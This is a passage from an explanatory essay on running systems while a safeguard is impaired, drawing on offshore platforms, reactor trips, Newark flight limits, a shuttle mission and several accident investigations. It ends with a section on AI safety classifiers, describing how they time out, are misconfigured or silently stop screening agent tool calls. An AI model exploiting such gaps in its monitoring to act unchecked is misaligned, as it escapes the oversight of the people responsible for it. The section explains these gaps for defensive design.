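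The second edition also limits how often a company can claim this credit for one sequence of events. The company may claim two layers of protection from the ordinary control system if something else started the sequence, but only one if the control system started it. For example, if that system also controls the reactor's feed and a fault makes it feed too fast, the 6-bar alarm uses the one permitted claim. A second operator watching a second alarm on the same system earns no further credit, because the fault that sped up the feed might also have disabled both alarms.

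With a truly independent operator who fails one time in ten, the 72-hour bypass looks like this:

| Protection during the 72 hours | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Trip working, fails once in 100 demands | 8.2×10⁻⁶ |
| Trip bypassed, independent operator | 8.2×10⁻⁵ |
| Trip bypassed, no substitute | 8.2×10⁻⁴ |

The operator removes 90 per cent of the risk of the bypass, but the three days are still ten times as dangerous as usual and carry as much risk as a month of normal running. If the trip normally failed only once in 1,000 demands, the same three days would be a hundred times as dangerous as usual. An operator alone therefore cannot fully replace a good trip, so the company also has to keep the bypass short or limit the process so that demands are rarer.

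Too much work can eliminate even the tenfold reduction. One person can watch a single gauge for eight hours, although it is tedious, but if the same person is also standing in for two other trips, a single loss of cooling water may require all three actions within a minute. NOPSEMA therefore tells operators to check that the people involved can manage their extra tasks in exceptional conditions as well as in steady operation, and that the planned action is practical in an emergency.

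### Several impaired safeguards offshore

An oil or gas platform has many safeguards against the same few accidents, and at any time some may be below standard. The platform's operator describes these safeguards in a safety case, the document that shows the regulator how the operator controls the risk of a major accident. Each safeguard has a performance standard, such as the flow a fire pump must deliver. When a safeguard no longer meets its standard and the operator wants to keep the platform running, the operator carries out an operational risk assessment.

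Under NOPSEMA's guidance, the platform's manager first applies any rule written in advance for that failure. If there isn't one, the manager must judge whether it is safe to operate during the assessment and, if it isn't, stop or isolate the equipment. The manager can order a shutdown before any assessment begins.

A team then works out what accident the failed safeguard was meant to prevent or limit, and how likely and severe that accident would be if nothing replaced it. They consider compensating measures in order of preference, record why they rejected any better one, and estimate the remaining risk. A low likelihood does not by itself justify continuing without effective measures. The team also sets an expiry date, and NOPSEMA discourages renewals, which it calls "re-setting the clock". If the company does not intend to restore the safeguard reasonably soon, it needs a revised safety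 case.

This works fairly well for one fault, but with several, the overall result can be wrong even when each assessment is sound. Suppose that gas leaks occur on part of a platform once in ten years. Gas detectors that shut down the process fail on one leak in 50, and the water deluge fails on one in 20. If a serious fire requires both to fail, it should happen once in 10,000 years. Losing the deluge makes a fire 20 times as likely, and losing the detectors makes it 50 times as likely. Losing both makes it 1,000 times as likely, or once in ten years. If two teams each assess one of these losses and assume the other safeguard works, both will miss the combined increase.

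Compensating measures can fail together. The team that assesses a broken fire pump on Monday might allow work to continue because the gas detectors would give early warning. If the detectors fail on Wednesday, Monday's assessment no longer holds, even though nothing has changed at the pump. Both assessments may also rely on the same technician to patrol the area. NOPSEMA therefore wants the manager to know which existing assessments rely on the newly failed equipment, and wants staff on the platform and onshore to see all current assessments together. It also suggests tracking how many assessments are open, though it warns that this number is not a direct measure of risk. Two faults in equipment that protects against the same fire may matter more than ten minor faults.

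British inspections suggest that companies often fall short of this. Jamieson and Yasinskiy (2023), in *Revealing weak signals of potential major accidents in the North Sea*, analysed 147 letters that HSE had sent to 56 companies after offshore inspections, containing 1,062 breaches of all kinds. Recurring failings included missing assessments, compensating measures that nobody had put in place, and a lack of criteria for deciding when to assess cumulative risk. Some companies had also based the expiry date on the repair time instead of the risk. If a part took six months to arrive, a platform could then operate for six months without a safeguard, whatever the danger.

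Jamieson and Yasinskiy do not report how many letters contained each failing, and their company sells safety software and training, so their analysis is more reliable on what goes wrong than on how often. But HSE later found similar problems when it inspected 13 North Sea production operators between January 2022 and May 2024 (HSE, 2025). According to *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme*, a report in the trade magazine HSM, the regulator found that cumulative risk was still a challenge and that the industry was prepared to accept greater degradation of its safeguards against major accidents.

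NOPSEMA's main remedy is for companies to write their responses before anything fails. Companies can foresee the loss of a fire pump, an emergency shutdown valve or a lifeboat, and can plan for it without the pressure of a stopped platform. The guidance recommends including these plans in the safety case, which may also let the company avoid a shutdown while it develops new measures. A plan still needs to be checked again when it is used, because the planners could not have known what else would be out of service.

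## How much risk does restricted operation remove?

When an operator stands in for a trip that normally fails once in 100 demands, accidents are about ten times as likely as when the trip is working. Restricting the process can offset this increase, but only if the restriction acts on the hazard the trip protects against and reduces the risk enough.

### Fewer demands, less harm or more time

The harm to expect from a hazard each year is a product of three quantities:

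**expected harm = demand rate × probability of failure on demand × harm per accident**

A restriction can reduce any of them. At the invented reactor, a lower feed rate mainly reduces the first, and it also reduces the second by giving the operator more time. Keeping people out of the building reduces the third.

Extra time helps most when the operator has slightly too little of it. If an operator would close the hand valve half a minute too late, halving the feed rate might double the time available and let the same person succeed nine times in ten. Doubling the time again would help much less, because extra time doesn't stop the alarm from failing or the valve from sticking.

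Keeping people away lowers the expected number of injuries but does not make bursts less likely. If one person is near the vessel instead of ten, a burst injures about a tenth as many people, but it does the same damage to the plant and releases the same chemicals. A company that has promised its regulator a maximum accident rate therefore cannot count this restriction towards meeting that limit.

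Every restriction must act on the hazard that the missing safeguard protected against. If the relief valve is out of service instead of the trip, a lower feed rate still helps against a runaway reaction, but it does nothing about a fire outside the vessel, which the valve also protected against. The company would need a different restriction for fire, such as a ban on welding nearby.

### Restoring the original accident rate

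Suppose again that the trip faces one demand in ten years and nothing behind it would prevent an accident.

| Condition | Demands per year | Probability of failure on demand | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip working | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Trip lost, nothing done | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Operator in place of the trip | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Operator, and demands cut tenfold | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
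| No operator, and demands cut a hundredfold | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

To restore the original accident rate, the restriction must cut demands by the same factor by which the probability of failure has risen. With the operator, that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1, so the restriction must cut demands by a factor of 10.

A tenfold cut is hard to achieve because demands usually have several causes. Suppose that of the 0.1 demands a year, 0.06 come from feeding too fast, 0.03 from a loss of cooling and 0.01 from a contaminated ingredient. A feed limit that prevents all the demands from fast feeding leaves 0.04 a year, which is only 2.5 times lower. Running a spare cooling pump might cut the demands from lost cooling to 0.003. The total is then 0.013, still above the target of 0.01, because contamination alone accounts for 0.01. The company must also test the ingredients. If testing halves the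 demands from contamination, the total falls to 0.008 a year, which meets the target.

Watching the plant cannot confirm how much risk a restriction removes, because a demand that comes once in ten years will probably not occur during a three-day repair, with or without the restriction. Engineers have to estimate the reduction by considering each cause of a demand separately, and they should also check that the restriction doesn't create new demands.

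The cut may also be smaller than it looks if the plant runs longer to make up for lost production. If demands per hour of running fall by a factor of five, but the reactor takes twice as long to make each tonne, demands per tonne fall by a factor of only 2.5.

A weaker restriction can be good enough for a short repair. With the operator in place and demands cut to a fifth, accidents are twice as likely as usual, so a three-day repair adds as much risk as three ordinary days. Six months under the same restriction would add as much risk as six ordinary months.

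### Fewer flights at Newark

In spring 2025, controllers handling flights to and from Newark, one of the main airports serving New York, repeatedly lost radar or radio. Yané (2025), in *FAA issues interim order to reduce flight arrival, departure rate*, reports a radio outage on 19 May, described as the fourth. The next day the FAA (2025) issued an interim order limiting the number of flights. The airport had been handling more than 80 an hour, according to NJBIZ, a New Jersey business publication.

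| Period | Hourly limit |
|---|---|
| From 20 May 2025, during daily runway works | 28 arrivals and 28 departures |
| From mid-June to 25 October 2025 | 34 arrivals and 34 departures |
| Weekends from September to December 2025, during further works | 28 arrivals and 28 departures |
| From 26 October 2025 to 24 October 2026 | 72 flights in total |

The weekend limits come from Gothamist's *Newark Airport flights are reduced through 2025 to smooth out delays* (2025), and the last row comes from the FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025).

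The runway works explain the difference between 56 flights an hour and 68. In its running statements on the airport, the FAA tied the rise from 28 arrivals an hour to 34 to the reopening of the runway, so that rise is not evidence about the radar or radios. In its final order of 6 June, the FAA named staffing and equipment as the causes of the drop from more than 80 flights an hour to 68, but the limits don't show how much each contributed. The distinction matters less for collision risk, because a shortage of controllers weakens the same safety function as a failed radar screen.

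The FAA presented the limits mainly as a way to reduce delays. The interim order was meant to relieve the inconvenience to travellers, and in August the FAA described the goal as maintaining safety while reducing delays. This emphasis is plausible because controllers can already hold aircraft on the ground when they cannot safely handle more, so a limit on the schedule mostly prevents a queue from forming.

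Limiting traffic reduces the danger if the radios fail. If each flight spends 15 minutes in the controllers' airspace, 80 flights an hour put about 20 aircraft there at once, which makes 190 pairs that could come into conflict. At 68 flights an hour there are 17 aircraft and 136 pairs, and at 56 there are 14 aircraft and 91 pairs. On this simple model, cutting traffic by 15 per cent removes 28 per cent of the possible conflicts, and cutting it by 30 per cent removes about half. A tenfold reduction in possible conflicts would require a limit of about 27 flights an hour. With fewer flights, aircraft can also fly further apart, so pilots and controllers have longer to notice a problem. The model overstates the danger in one respect, since controllers have already spaced the aircraft when an outage begins.

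The limits had to apply all day because the outages were brief and unpredictable. If controllers had restricted traffic only after noticing an outage of a minute or two, the aircraft would already have been in the air, and nobody could have removed them before the radio came back.

In September, after comments from the airport operator and the airlines, the FAA extended the limits and raised them from 68 to 72. In the same model, the increase adds about an eighth to the number of possible conflicts. NJBIZ reported that the lower limit, along with new technology and more controllers, had helped United Airlines have its best operational summer at Newark. This is good evidence that the limits achieved their stated purpose, but punctuality doesn't measure the risk of a collision.

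### Shortening a Space Shuttle mission

A restriction can also limit how long the system runs. The Space Shuttle *Columbia* launched on mission STS-83 on 4 April 1997 with seven people aboard. NASA had planned 16 days in orbit, plus two in reserve. The shuttle had three fuel cells, which made electricity from hydrogen and oxygen. According to the *STS 83 Space Shuttle Mission Report*, the crew shut down fuel cell 2 after about two days because of an abnormal voltage reading in one part of it. A failing cell can let its hydrogen and oxygen mix, with a risk of fire or explosion.

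NASA had written its response in advance, as a set of flight rules. AmericaSpace's *A Mirror-Image Flight* (2017) quotes the astronaut Chris Hadfield, who was relaying messages to the crew from Mission Control and at first thought a sensor was at fault. One rule still required the crew to shut down the fuel cell, and another then required the mission to end because only two cells were fully working. On 6 April, after the crew had failed to clear the fault, mission managers declared a "minimum duration flight", and *Columbia* landed on 8 April.

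According to Spaceline, a spaceflight history website, a single fuel cell could have supported the shuttle in orbit and during landing. The crew therefore still had one more cell than they needed, and the rule protected them against losing both remaining cells. To estimate how much risk the shorter flight removed, suppose each cell independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day.

| Working fuel cells | Days left in orbit | Chance of losing all of them |
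|---|---|---|
| Three | 14 | 2.7×10⁻⁶ |
| Two | 14 | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| Two | 2 | 4×10⁻⁶ |

Cutting the remaining time sevenfold reduces the risk 49-fold, because both remaining cells have to fail within the shorter period. That almost makes up for the lost cell. But if the remaining cells share a weakness, so that one failure in ten disables both, the shorter flight cuts the risk only about eightfold. The crew could not rule out a shared weakness because they did not know what was wrong with cell 2.

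The main objection to forced shutdown also doesn't apply to ending a shuttle mission early, as long as the crew has time to prepare and can land at a normal site. A reactor that keeps running through a repair may avoid a shutdown altogether, but a shuttle has to land eventually, so returning early doesn't add a landing.

After the early return, NASA flew the same shuttle, crew and payload again in July 1997 for almost 16 days, according to NASA's *STS-94*. The shuttle programme lost two crews in 135 missions, or about one in 70. By that record, the second launch and landing exposed the crew to far more risk than the early return removed in the table. This does not prove the rule wrong, because the flight rules did not require NASA to repeat the mission and the invented failure rate may be too low. But anyone judging a restriction should count the risk of doing the postponed work later. The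 easiest time to act was before the first launch, when the same cell had given erratic readings and managers cleared it to fly.

### Keeping an airliner near land

Alaska Airlines put a new Boeing 737-9 into service in November 2023. A warning light for its cabin pressure system came on during flights on 7 December, 3 January and 4 January. The airline then kept the aircraft off certain extended-range flights, which take twin-engine airliners far from any airport, so that it would be near a maintenance base if the light came on again. According to Airways, an aviation magazine, this followed an internal policy for aircraft with repeated faults and ruled out flights to Hawaii. A faulty fuel pump, whose repair the airline had deferred under its minimum equipment list, restricted the aircraft in the same way.

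On 5 January 2024, six minutes after the aircraft left Portland, Oregon, for southern California, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out at about 14,800 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the pilots landed back at Portland about 14 minutes later.

The US accident investigators found no evidence linking the pressure warnings to the loss of the panel. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) attributes the warnings to a microchip in the pressure controllers that probably failed intermittently. The aircraft had two controllers, with one always in reserve. Detailed flight data survived for the last two warnings before the accident, and both times the reserve took over and the cabin pressure stayed normal. The panel came off because Boeing workers had removed the four bolts that held it down and closed it without them. It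 then moved upwards over the aircraft's 154 flights until it slipped free. The NTSB could not determine whether any air had leaked around the panel on earlier flights, because the pressure system might have made up for a small leak without leaving a trace.

The restriction made sense for the fault the airline knew about. But both controllers had recorded the same fault, and the manufacturer found it in ten other units, all with chips from the same production lot as the ones in this aircraft. The reserve controller was therefore less independent than it seemed. If both had failed, the pilots could have controlled the pressure by hand, and a nearby airport would have reduced how long they needed to do so.

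Staying near land also helps with emergencies that nobody has foreseen. After an aircraft loses cabin pressure, pilots must descend to an altitude where people can breathe, and the aircraft burns more fuel there. This is manageable 20 minutes from a runway but much more serious halfway to Hawaii. NTSB member J. Todd Inman wrote that the blowout could have ended in tragedy over the Pacific. A limit on the reactor's feed rate has no such general benefit, because it protects only against the demands it prevents. Therefore, when the cause of a fault is unclear, a restriction that reduces the harm from many kinds of accident is the safer choice.

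However, the restriction contributed little to the outcome on 5 January, because an aircraft bound for Hawaii would also have been close to Portland six minutes after take-off. The low altitude was also luck, and the two seats beside the hole happened to be empty because their passengers had arrived late at the airport. On another overland flight, the panel might have come off at cruising altitude, with a greater pressure difference, thinner air and people walking about the cabin.

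Changing the route could not make the blowout less likely either. The NTSB concluded that the vibration and flexing of ordinary flight had moved the panel, and an aircraft on short routes takes off and lands more often. Pilots could not easily have seen the gap during a normal inspection from the ground. Mechanics would have had to remove the cabin wall to check for the bolts, and they had no reason to do that because of a faulty chip in a pressure controller.

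## Why have graded responses failed in accidents?

Alaska Airlines restricted its aircraft because of a known fault, but a different defect then caused the panel to blow out. The failures were more direct in four other accidents, where official investigators found that people had kept a system running, or started one up, while a safeguard against that accident was out of service. Their findings are fairly secure, but claims about what a different rule would have achieved are inference.

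### Southall, 1997

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed passenger train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. The crash killed seven people and injured 139.

The train carried two safeguards against a driver missing a signal. The automatic warning system (AWS) rings a bell in the cab as the train approaches a green signal and sounds a horn for a caution or stop signal. If the driver does not respond to the horn within a few seconds, AWS applies the brakes. Automatic train protection (ATP) calculates a safe speed and brakes the train if the driver exceeds it.

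Neither the AWS nor the ATP was working. The operator, Great Western Trains, had a depot that failed to find and repair a fault in the AWS, and another driver had isolated the system because of it. The ATP was switched off. Great Western was still treating it as a trial and did not insist that drivers use it.

Under the railway's rule book, operators had to take a train with a failed AWS out of service at the first suitable place, but only if this caused no delay or cancellation. Nothing replaced the missing warnings. The driver was alone in the cab, and his speed limit was not reduced, on a line where trains ran at up to 125 mph. He missed two caution signals and braked only when he saw the red signal.

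A public inquiry led by John Uff put the driver's failure to respond to those signals first among the causes. It also blamed Great Western for poor maintenance and for not reacting when the AWS was isolated. It criticised Railtrack, which owned the track, because no rule prevented a high-speed train from running normally with its AWS isolated.

The condition about delay made continued operation the default, because withdrawing a busy passenger train almost always delays somebody and the rule therefore rarely required it. The condition also made the length of the outage depend on the timetable instead of the risk.

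A restriction might have been enough. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so limiting the train to 60 mph would have cut its braking distance to less than a quarter of that at 125 mph. A driver who braked at the sight of the red signal might then have stopped in time, or at least hit the freight train at a much lower speed. A second person in the cab might have noticed the caution signals.

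The railway later tightened its rules on running with defective equipment. Britain also fitted a simpler automatic braking system, the train protection and warning system (TPWS), across the network. But in March 2015 the crew of a steam locomotive, *Tangmere*, disabled the TPWS when they isolated the automatic warning system (AWS) to get round an automatic brake application. The train then passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett, though there was no collision. The driver had missed the previous signal, probably because activity in the cab had distracted him, so he needed the protection the crew had disabled.

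### Spanair 5022, 2008

On 20 August 2008 a Spanair MD-82 stalled just after taking off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people aboard. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that let an airliner fly slowly. An alarm should have sounded as they increased power for take-off, but it did not.

*Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012) recounts that the crew had already abandoned one departure that afternoon. The outside air temperature probe was reading far too high, reaching 104°C according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people*. The probe's heater, which keeps ice off it in flight, was running on the ground, where it should be off.

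Mechanics consulted the minimum equipment list, which allowed the aircraft to fly without the heater if the crew expected no icing. It was a hot summer day. They opened the heater's circuit breaker, the reading returned to normal, and the aircraft left.

The entry in the list covered a heater that did not work, but this heater was running when it should have been off, which suggested that it was receiving a signal that the aircraft was in flight. On the MD-82, relay R2-5 switches the heater off on the ground and helps to enable the take-off alarm, which operates only on the ground. If the relay behaved as though the aircraft were in the air, it could have turned on the heater and silenced the alarm. The list would not have allowed the aircraft to leave with a failed take-off alarm, but nobody knew that the alarm had failed.

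Disconnecting the heater did not itself disable the alarm. Defense Daily reports that when US investigators tested a similar aircraft on the ground, the alarm worked normally with only the heater's breaker open, but did not sound when they opened the breaker for the R2-5 relay. The mechanics at Madrid removed a visible symptom but did not fix the underlying fault, whatever it was.

The relay explanation is plausible but unproven. *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011), the official report by Spain's air accident investigation commission (CIAIAC), covers three laboratory analyses of the relay between June 2009 and March 2011. According to the summary published by the Aviation Safety Network, CIAIAC still could not reliably establish why the alarm had failed. It listed the silent alarm as a contributing factor, along with poor coordination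 between the pilots after their preparations were interrupted.

CIAIAC found that the main cause was the crew's failure to set the flaps and slats. The pilots missed several chances to catch the mistake. They did not check the lever or the indicator lights after starting the engines, and they skipped the flap and slat check while taxiing. Their last visual check "was not a real check" of the instruments, according to the text reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

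COPAC, Spain's professional association for airline pilots, said in its *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) that parts of the report led readers to misinterpret its conclusions and that the investigation had not met its purpose. COPAC has an interest in how much blame falls on pilots, but it has a fair point if readers conclude that the crew's mistake makes the alarm unimportant, since the alarm exists to warn crews who make that mistake.

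There had been a warning the year before, in 2007, when an MD-83 took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted and no alarm sounded. The pilots regained control and nobody was hurt. CIAIAC found that the breaker for the ground control relay had been open since a maintenance check in Madrid the previous night, so the aircraft's systems operated as if it were already flying. The pilots later had trouble finding the open breaker because mechanics had used it so often that its white marking had turned grey.

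Spanair's crews normally tested the alarm before the first flight of the day, so a fault that developed later could stay hidden until the next morning. After the Madrid accident, the European Aviation Safety Agency ordered a test before every flight. The test takes a few seconds and would probably have revealed the fault at Madrid if the relay was the cause, though it might have missed an intermittent fault.

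### Bayer CropScience, 2008

Eight days after the Madrid crash, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers and injuring eight. The vessel, called the residue treater, decomposed leftover methomyl, a pesticide, by heating it in solvent.

Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, so the solvent has to be hot before methomyl is added. In hot solvent, methomyl breaks down about as fast as it arrives, and very little builds up. If the solvent is too cool, methomyl accumulates, and a large quantity can decompose almost at once in a runaway reaction when the mixture warms up. An interlock therefore kept methomyl out of the vessel until operators had filled it with clean solvent and heated the solvent to a minimum temperature.

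The operators bypassed the interlock during the start-up and relied on the heat of the reaction to warm the vessel. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the heater had long had difficulty reaching the required temperature and that staff had grown used to this workaround. On 28 August too much methomyl had accumulated, and the reaction ran away. When the pressure rose, control room staff sent two workers outside to investigate, and an explosion killed both.

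The company's written procedure did not allow this shortcut, and nothing equivalent replaced the interlock. Measuring the methomyl in the vessel might have revealed the danger, but watching the pressure could not have revealed it in time because, as in a batch reactor, shutting off the feed may be too late once the pressure rises.

Other protection was missing too. The plant was restarting after a long maintenance stop, with a new control system that operators had not fully learned to use. According to Safety News Alert's *Pressure on production factored into fatal explosion*, Bayer started the unit before finishing equipment checks, computer calibration and the pre-start-up safety review. Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* also mentions inadequate training and pressure to resume production. Monitors for methyl isocyanate, the highly toxic gas that caused the 1984 Bhopal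 disaster, were out of service. Emergency staff assumed the monitors were working and took the lack of an alarm as evidence that no gas had escaped.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's full report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), lists hazard analysis and the pre-start-up review among its key issues. In *Bayer CropScience Pesticide Waste Tank Explosion* (2011), the Board recommended that Bayer revise its procedures to cover every operating mode, including start-up, temporary operation and emergency shutdown. The Board also wanted West Virginia to create its own programme for overseeing chemical plants, according to its *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011). Bayer stopped making methyl isocyanate at the site in 2011.

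The heater was too weak for the plant to start in the approved way, and better procedures would not have fixed that. The bypass permanently took the place of a repair. Each start-up gave operators a reason to bypass the interlock, and each successful one made the bypass look safer than it was.

### Überlingen, 2002

Late on 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich. Only one controller was at the screens because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice Skyguide's managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights.

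Technicians were working on the radar computers and the telephone system. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, found that several aids were unavailable or weakened at the same time.

| Aid lost | Protection that remained |
|---|---|
| Visual alert for aircraft on a collision course | An audible alert, the controller's own watch on the screen, and wider spacing between aircraft |
| Main telephone lines to other control centres | A backup line, which had a fault that nobody had noticed |
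| Second controller at the screens | The first controller, who could call his colleague back |

Someone considering any single row might reasonably have allowed work to continue. As a compensating measure for the radar work, Skyguide had raised the minimum spacing between aircraft from five nautical miles to seven. But a wider minimum protects aircraft only if a controller notices that two of them are about to break it. Most of the remaining protection depended on the same controller's attention, and nobody had assessed the combination.

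Then a delayed airliner needed guidance into the nearby Friedrichshafen airport. The controller had to move between two workstations and two radio frequencies, and he spent time trying to telephone the airport on the faulty line. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received an alert on their own system about the two aircraft and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict about 43 seconds before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance system issued a climb command to the Russian crew and a descend command to the cargo crew. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the system, so both aircraft descended. The audible alert sounded in the Zurich control room about half a minute before the collision, but nobody there reported hearing it.

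The BFU found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Russian crew had acted against the instruction from their collision-avoidance system. It also blamed Skyguide's staffing and international rules that did not say clearly enough which instruction pilots should obey. The controllers had received poor information about the technical work and did not know that the visual alert would be off. A controller who expects an alert may reasonably look away from a quiet part of the screen, so knowing that it was off would have given them a reason to keep checking or to call a colleague back.

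Skyguide stopped leaving one controller alone at night. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide flying standards, clarified that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

### Would stricter shutdown rules have prevented these accidents?

The Southall accident gives fairly strong support to the claim that operation should stop whenever a safeguard fails, but the Madrid accident gives it little.

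| Accident | Stricter rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Southall | Withdraw a train as soon as its AWS fails | The train would not have been running at high speed without warnings |
| Madrid | Ground an aircraft if its take-off alarm fails | None, because nobody knew about the failure |
| Madrid | Ground an aircraft until mechanics explain every fault | The aircraft would not have left when it did |
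| Institute | Forbid start-up with the interlock bypassed | Little, unless something forced staff to obey |
| Überlingen | Close or reduce the airspace before disabling several aids | The two aircraft would probably have flown elsewhere or had more attention |

Withdrawing the train at Southall would have prevented that journey, but a working AWS doesn't guarantee that a driver will stop, because drivers can cancel the horn out of habit. Two years later, at Ladbroke Grove on the same route into London, a driver with a working AWS passed a red signal and 31 people died. Switching on the ATP would have been better protection than replacing one AWS-dependent train with another.

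A rule that grounded aircraft for every unexplained fault would have prevented the accident at Madrid, but it would be very disruptive, because airliners often have minor faults that mechanics cannot always reproduce at the gate. A narrower rule would be to find the cause whenever equipment is working at the wrong time, because that suggests a fault in whatever controls it. If the mechanics had traced the heater's behaviour to the relay, they would have had a strong reason to test the alarm. The rule for a heater that has burnt out could stay as lenient as before.

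At Institute, the plant was already safely stopped before the start-up, so the usual concern about the danger of shutting down did not apply. There was a good case for refusing to start, and the interlock already enforced that refusal, but the staff overrode it. They could have ignored a stricter written rule as well. Bayer needed to repair the heater and make the interlock hard to bypass without approval from someone who was not under pressure to resume production.

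Shutting down the Zurich control centre after the work had begun would have been dangerous, because aircraft already in the airspace still needed a controller. Skyguide could have reduced the risk earlier by doing the radar and telephone work on different nights, reducing traffic in advance or keeping both controllers at their screens. A rule that forced a stop only after the complete loss of radar would not have applied, since the radar was still working with reduced capability.

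Stricter rules would therefore have helped most where people knew about the outage and could stop without creating much danger. They would have done little about a hidden fault or a deliberate breach. In three of the four cases, a modest measure might also have been enough: a speed limit at Southall, an alarm test at Madrid, and a second controller at Zurich. Nobody can prove this, because the same people might have failed in another way.

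### The outages that end safely

Accident reports don't record how often graded responses succeed, because investigators examine the train that crashed with its AWS isolated but not the trains that reached London in the same condition. Selecting accidents in which a safeguard was out of service also guarantees that every case will have a missing safeguard, however safe such outages usually are.

Accident reports alone cannot show whether substitutes for a lost safety function make accidents less likely, because they don't show how common substitutes are across all outages. For example, investigators might examine ten accidents during outages and find that in eight of them the operator had provided no substitute. If 80 per cent of all outages have no substitute, the accident rate is the same with and without one. If only 20 per cent have none, those outages are 16 times as likely to end in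 an accident as outages with a substitute.

Accident reports also leave out the harm that a stricter rule would have caused. Suppose that continuing to operate with a certain fault leads to one accident per million outages, and shutting down leads to two. If the rule lets operators continue, investigators will eventually find an accident that a shutdown would have prevented. They cannot investigate the accidents that shutdowns would have caused, because those never happened. A regulator who learns only from accidents could therefore require shutdowns and double the accident rate.

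The reports are still good evidence that a mechanism exists. The Überlingen accident shows that separate outages can leave everything to one overloaded person, though not how often this happens. Investigators also look for related events that did not end in disaster. CIAIAC's report on Madrid includes earlier cases of high probe readings on the ground, collected from Boeing, Spanair and other airlines. Spanair had one in September 2006 and another in May 2008. These cases show that a hot probe does not usually lead to a crash. The list is probably incomplete, because mechanics who fix a small fault quickly have little reason to report it.

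Near misses can reveal a weakness before anyone dies. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets almost collided after one crew obeyed a controller instead of their collision-avoidance system. The violent manoeuvre that prevented the collision injured about 100 people. The same conflict between instructions contributed to the Überlingen collision eighteen months later, before the international rules had changed.

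To estimate how safe a graded response is, an industry would have to record ordinary outages as well: what failed, how long it was out, what replaced it, whether a demand occurred and how the outage ended. The nuclear industry does part of this. US operators must report a shutdown that their technical specifications force them to complete, so Mann could count these shutdowns, but they do not generally have to report repairs finished before the deadline. Even a full record would provide little information about very rare accidents, but it could show how often substitutes were missing and how often people discovered an outage late.

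## What do AI products do when a safety check is unavailable?

Developers of AI products have to program the response to a failed safety check in advance, because a check may fail for two seconds in the middle of a request, with nobody watching. Reactor operators and airline mechanics, by contrast, usually have minutes or hours to choose a response when a safeguard fails.

Many of these checks are classifiers, models that sort their input into categories such as safe and unsafe. A classifier can screen a user's messages to a chatbot or the chatbot's answers. It can also screen the actions of an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, for example by running commands on a computer. The surrounding software normally waits for the classifier's result before it lets the message, answer or action through.

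A classifier can fail on a demand (here, a harmful request, answer or action) by returning the wrong verdict or no verdict at all. A wrong verdict may go unnoticed, but software can detect a missing one immediately and switch to a fallback.

### How a classifier can give no verdict

The simplest failure is a timeout. The data company Databricks offers classifiers, which it calls guardrails, for its customers' AI applications. According to the company's *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, each check gets up to two 15-second attempts.

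The classifier's server may also be overloaded and reject the request, or the classifier's reply may be unreadable. For example, Databricks uses a language model as the classifier and needs its reply in a fixed format. If a customer's own instructions tell the model to answer yes or no, the reply doesn't fit the format and the software cannot read it.

Waiting a few seconds often fixes an overload but not a misconfiguration. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a customer whose Amazon cloud account lacks permission to use the classifier model. Every check then fails until somebody grants access.

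The classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also become unavailable when a conversation is too long for it to read, or when a separate safety filter blocks the conversation from being processed because of earlier content. Because these blocks happen in conversations that have already triggered another filter, they may not be independent of danger, and the simple accident-rate formula could underestimate the risk.

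A misconfigured check may also never run. *Guardrail Behavior* is the guide to the checks in AISIX, a gateway that passes requests from an organisation's applications to AI models. An administrator attaches each check to a target such as a team or a model. If someone later deletes that team, the check stays in the settings but no longer inspects that team's traffic. The dashboard marks a check with no attachments, and the gateway logs one warning, but requests still go through.

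Microsoft's AI platform, Foundry, has a similar problem. Microsoft explains that an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model it runs on. If the model's settings screen for violence but the agent's settings do not cover its use of tools, nothing screens the agent's tool calls for violence. These outages are unrevealed and produce no timeout or error, so no fallback starts.

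Other configuration mistakes produce visible errors. Microsoft says, for example, that Foundry rejects requests that name a nonexistent filter policy and returns an error message.

### No verdict and an unsafe verdict

If a fail-closed system blocks an action, the user or agent needs to know whether the classifier flagged it as unsafe or failed to return a result. An agent should drop a flagged action or ask the user about it, but can reasonably retry an action blocked by a timeout. An agent that mistakes a timeout for an unsafe flag may abandon a necessary and harmless step, and staff who count both as blocked attacks will overestimate how often attacks occur.

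When a guardrail blocks a request, Databricks returns an error message that names the guardrail, but for a timeout it returns the code DEADLINE_EXCEEDED. AISIX can use the code "guardrail_unavailable".

Before version 2.1.225, when the separate safety filter refused the classifier's request, Claude Code gave Claude the same message as for a genuine block. It also counted the refusal towards the number of blocks that pauses automatic approval. Claude Code now still denies the action, but tells Claude that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that Claude should continue with other tasks.

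### Azure OpenAI lets the request through

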